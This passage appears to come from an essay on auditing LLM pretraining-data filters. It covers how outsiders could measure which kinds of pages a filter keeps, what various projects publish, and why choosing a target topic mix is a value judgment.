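Outsiders can check a filter only if they know enough to rerun it or can see what it rejected. For a classifier with a reference set, they need the positive and negative examples or the trained classifier. For a classifier based on an LLM's grades, they need the prompt and the graded pages. In both cases, they also need the cut-off or sampling rule, the earlier filtering steps, and the overall keep rate.

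A random sample of rejected pages would allow a simple audit even if the classifier stayed secret. Suppose a group makes up a share $a$ of the kept pages and $b$ of the rejected ones, and the overall keep rate is $r$. The group's own keep rate is

$$r_g=\frac{r\,a}{r\,a+(1-r)\,b}.$$

If a developer released random samples of the pages its filter kept and rejected, along with the share of all pages kept, outsiders could measure how the filter treats different groups of pages. They could apply their own labels for topic, dialect or viewpoint, including ones the developer never considered. For example, if recipes are 2% of the kept pages and 4.2% of the rejected ones, and the filter keeps 10% of all pages, it keeps about 5% of the recipes. Measuring a keep rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points takes about 1,000 randomly chosen pages from the group, so a group that makes up 1% of the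 pool requires a sample of about 100,000 pages.

Some projects already publish much of this. Wettig and colleagues released their comparisons, their rating model and a corpus of 260 billion tokens with ratings for every document, including those they did not select. Nemotron-CC is divided by quality level, and its developers released the two classifiers they trained. Its low levels do not include every rejected page, because pages also had to pass fixed rules. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that most corpora come with little more than a web address and a few quality scores for each document, so users can change the threshold but not much else.

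Developers can also do part of the audit themselves. Li and colleagues labelled every document before cleaning to see how each later step affected each subject. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* compares the topics of its corpus before and after filtering. Counting words is even faster, and OpenAI counted selected words in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.

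Publishing rejected pages may release private, copyrighted or abusive text, though publishing only their addresses and scores would avoid some of the problem. Publishing the classifier also makes it easier to write unsuitable pages that score well. Outside researchers could instead get access under an agreement, but this would limit who can check the results.

### Choosing a target mix

All of these corrections depend on a view of what the corpus should contain. OpenAI tried to match the balance of the unfiltered data, which for a text corpus would preserve the web's imbalances. A developer who instead wanted to represent the world's English speakers would need to decide whether to count each person equally, even though some write far more than others.

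Weighting all topics equally is not neutral, because the result depends on how the topics are defined. With WebOrganizer's 24 topics, each would make up 4.2% of the text. Compared with the pool, fashion's share would nearly double and politics' share would fall by almost half. Splitting politics into domestic and foreign affairs would then almost double the share of political text, even though the pages in the pool would be the same.

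Researchers who group documents automatically must still choose a target for data selection, and they can't determine the right one by measuring the corpus. *DAiSy* (2026), a method that selects data during training, sorts FineWeb documents into 16 clusters and gives each cluster equal weight in its target, which spreads the weight over many subjects. The clusters contain between 3.8 and 9.2 million documents, so a document in the smallest cluster counts about 2.4 times as much as one in the largest. The study also tests a target made up of pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 4 or higher, which favors text that resembles a textbook.

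Benchmark scores can't settle which data mix to aim for, since different benchmarks favour different mixes. Wettig and colleagues write that what would make a pre-training corpus fair is still "up for debate". Developers can at least state the mix they aimed for, so that others can judge that choice separately from how well the filter achieved it.
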